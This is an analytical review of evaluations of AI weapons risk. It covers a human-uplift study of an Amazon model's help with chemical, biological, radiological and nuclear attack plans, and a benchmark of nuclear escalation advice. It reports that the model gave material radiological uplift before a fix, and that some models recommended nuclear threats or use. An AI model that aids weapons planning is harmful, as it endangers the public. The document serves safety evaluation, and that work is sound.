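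Requiring a minimum effect size makes sense because a very large study can find significant differences that don't matter. The correction protects against chance findings. With 20 comparisons, for example, each would need a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. But this stricter threshold means the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The generative comparison for radiological weapons had only 35 plans with the model and 85 without it, and the other comparisons were not much larger.

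### What the study found

Only the radiological part met the criterion for material uplift. The biological and nuclear parts showed none. In the chemical part, revised plans scored better on operational measures, but the model produced no technical gain. The table gives the main results. The delivery thresholds come from databases of past plots and nuclear thefts.

| Weapon type | Participants | Plans made with the model | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery | Threshold for delivery |
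|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 90 | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | 139 | 94 | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | 120 | 78 | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear (acquiring and moving material) | 135 | 91 | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

In the nuclear part of the study, participants planned how to acquire nuclear material and move it across a border, but they did not have to plan how to build a weapon. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether the model could help with weapons design, the subject that secrecy makes hardest to test. Gupta and colleagues regard theft and smuggling as the main risk, which fits the view that material is the chief obstacle.

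The chemical results show that a model can instruct well without providing uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of cases, slightly more often than for radiological weapons, yet people with the model wrote no better technical plans than people with a search engine. The model would presumably have scored high on a chemistry knowledge test, and that score would have overstated how much the model helped these participants.

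The results also support reporting radiological and nuclear weapons separately. The instruction ratings were 68% for radiological and 26% for nuclear, so a joint category would have had a rate of about 45%, which is not close to either.

### How far to trust the radiological result

The main result is less clear than it looks in the table. The rule requires a gain both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, but for the radiological results, Gupta and colleagues mention a significant gain only in technical measures for plans written from scratch. Elsewhere they call the radiological result "slightly above" the threshold, and they recommend further work only on generative uplift.

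The revised plans are weaker evidence because the crossover group had four more hours on the second day, and no group spent those hours revising without the model. Some of any improvement could therefore come from the extra time. This matters most for chemistry, where the only gain was in revised plans. Radiological plans written from scratch don't have this problem.

The threshold for success was also easier to pass for radiological plans than for chemical ones. In the database that Gupta and colleagues used, 3 of 42 radiological plots led to the use of a weapon, which gives a threshold of 7%. For chemical plots, the figure was 214 of 387, or 55%. The radiological plans had an estimated 23% chance of delivery, which was enough to pass their own threshold but would have failed the chemical one. With only three cases of use, the true radiological rate could plausibly be anywhere from about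 1.5% to 19.5%, but the 23% estimate is above that whole range, so the plans would probably have passed anyway.

The experts' estimates may be too high. For radiological plans, they put the chance of mass casualties at 21%, almost as high as the chance of delivery. This implies that nearly every weapon used would harm about 100 people, but none of the three uses in the database harmed that many. The experts judged plans on paper and couldn't check their estimates against results, because nobody could ethically carry out the plans. In the 2025 laboratory trial in biology, where participants had to do the work, most failed with or without a model.

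Gupta and colleagues chose some of the cut-offs by judgement. They required only 10% of the rated cases to reach expert-level instruction, and all four weapon types passed. The differences between weapon types may partly reflect the tasks and the participants. The radiological participants had studied something about radiation, for instance, while the nuclear ones might have had no scientific training.

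Finally, Amazon tested its own model, which it doesn't name, with a contractor whose staff helped write the paper. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same version because Amazon tested the model before release and then changed it, adding training examples aimed at the radiological weakness and updating its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it, but they don't give the new scores or say how many people took part.

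### The case for radiological tests

Despite these problems, the study weakens the case for leaving radiological weapons out of a benchmark. The radiological part was the only one to meet the criterion. It should have shown little uplift if scarce materials or secret knowledge made a model's help irrelevant. The experts also considered how participants would obtain what they needed, and still gave the radiological plans the best chance of success. One study can't establish that language models are more dangerous in this field than in the others, but this one is enough that developers who don't test for radiological risk should have to justify that choice.

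Amazon's automated tests covered only biology and chemistry, so they could not have revealed a radiological weakness. The company's larger study found one, which Amazon says it fixed before release.

Although biology showed the least uplift of the four types, the study doesn't imply that developers should test it less, because a pandemic could kill far more people than a radiological weapon. Developers could reasonably add a modest radiological test. Fifty or a hundred requests, each paired with a harmless question from medicine or radiation safety, would be enough to roughly estimate the unsafe and over-refusal rates. This would be much cheaper than another study with 500 people, but it would measure only whether models comply, not how much uplift they provide.

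Nuclear weapons are harder to test. A public refusal test is feasible for them too, but a meaningful test of design knowledge probably requires people with security clearances. Outsiders can expect at most a summary of the results of that test from a body such as the NNSA.

### Tests of nuclear judgement

Some nuclear benchmarks test what a model would advise a government to do, rather than whether it would help someone obtain a weapon. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) introduced the most detailed of these in August, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and at Scale AI, the company that runs the FORTRESS leaderboard.

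The benchmark has 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In 76 of them, a state in a crisis has to decide how far to escalate. The other 75 are split equally among arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to pursue nuclear weapons. The model picks from a fixed list of options, and there is no correct answer.

Jensen and colleagues put different real countries into the scenarios and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times and collected 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses in which the model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

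The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model tends to recommend. Averages can mislead too, since Gemini chose not to escalate more often than any other model (58% of the time) but also chose actual nuclear use most often (1.9%).

These results matter to anyone who wants to use a language model in defence planning, but they don't measure whether a model would help someone with a nuclear weapon. A model should refuse a request for that kind of help, whereas a refusal in this benchmark leaves the question unanswered. A model could also do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, one that always advised restraint might still give a smuggler useful information.

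This confusion is easiest to make with the 25 scenarios about pursuing nuclear weapons. The model has to say whether a state should build the weapons, not how, so it needs no technical knowledge. A developer could truthfully report this benchmark as a nuclear test and still have no evidence about whether its model would help someone acquire material or build a device.
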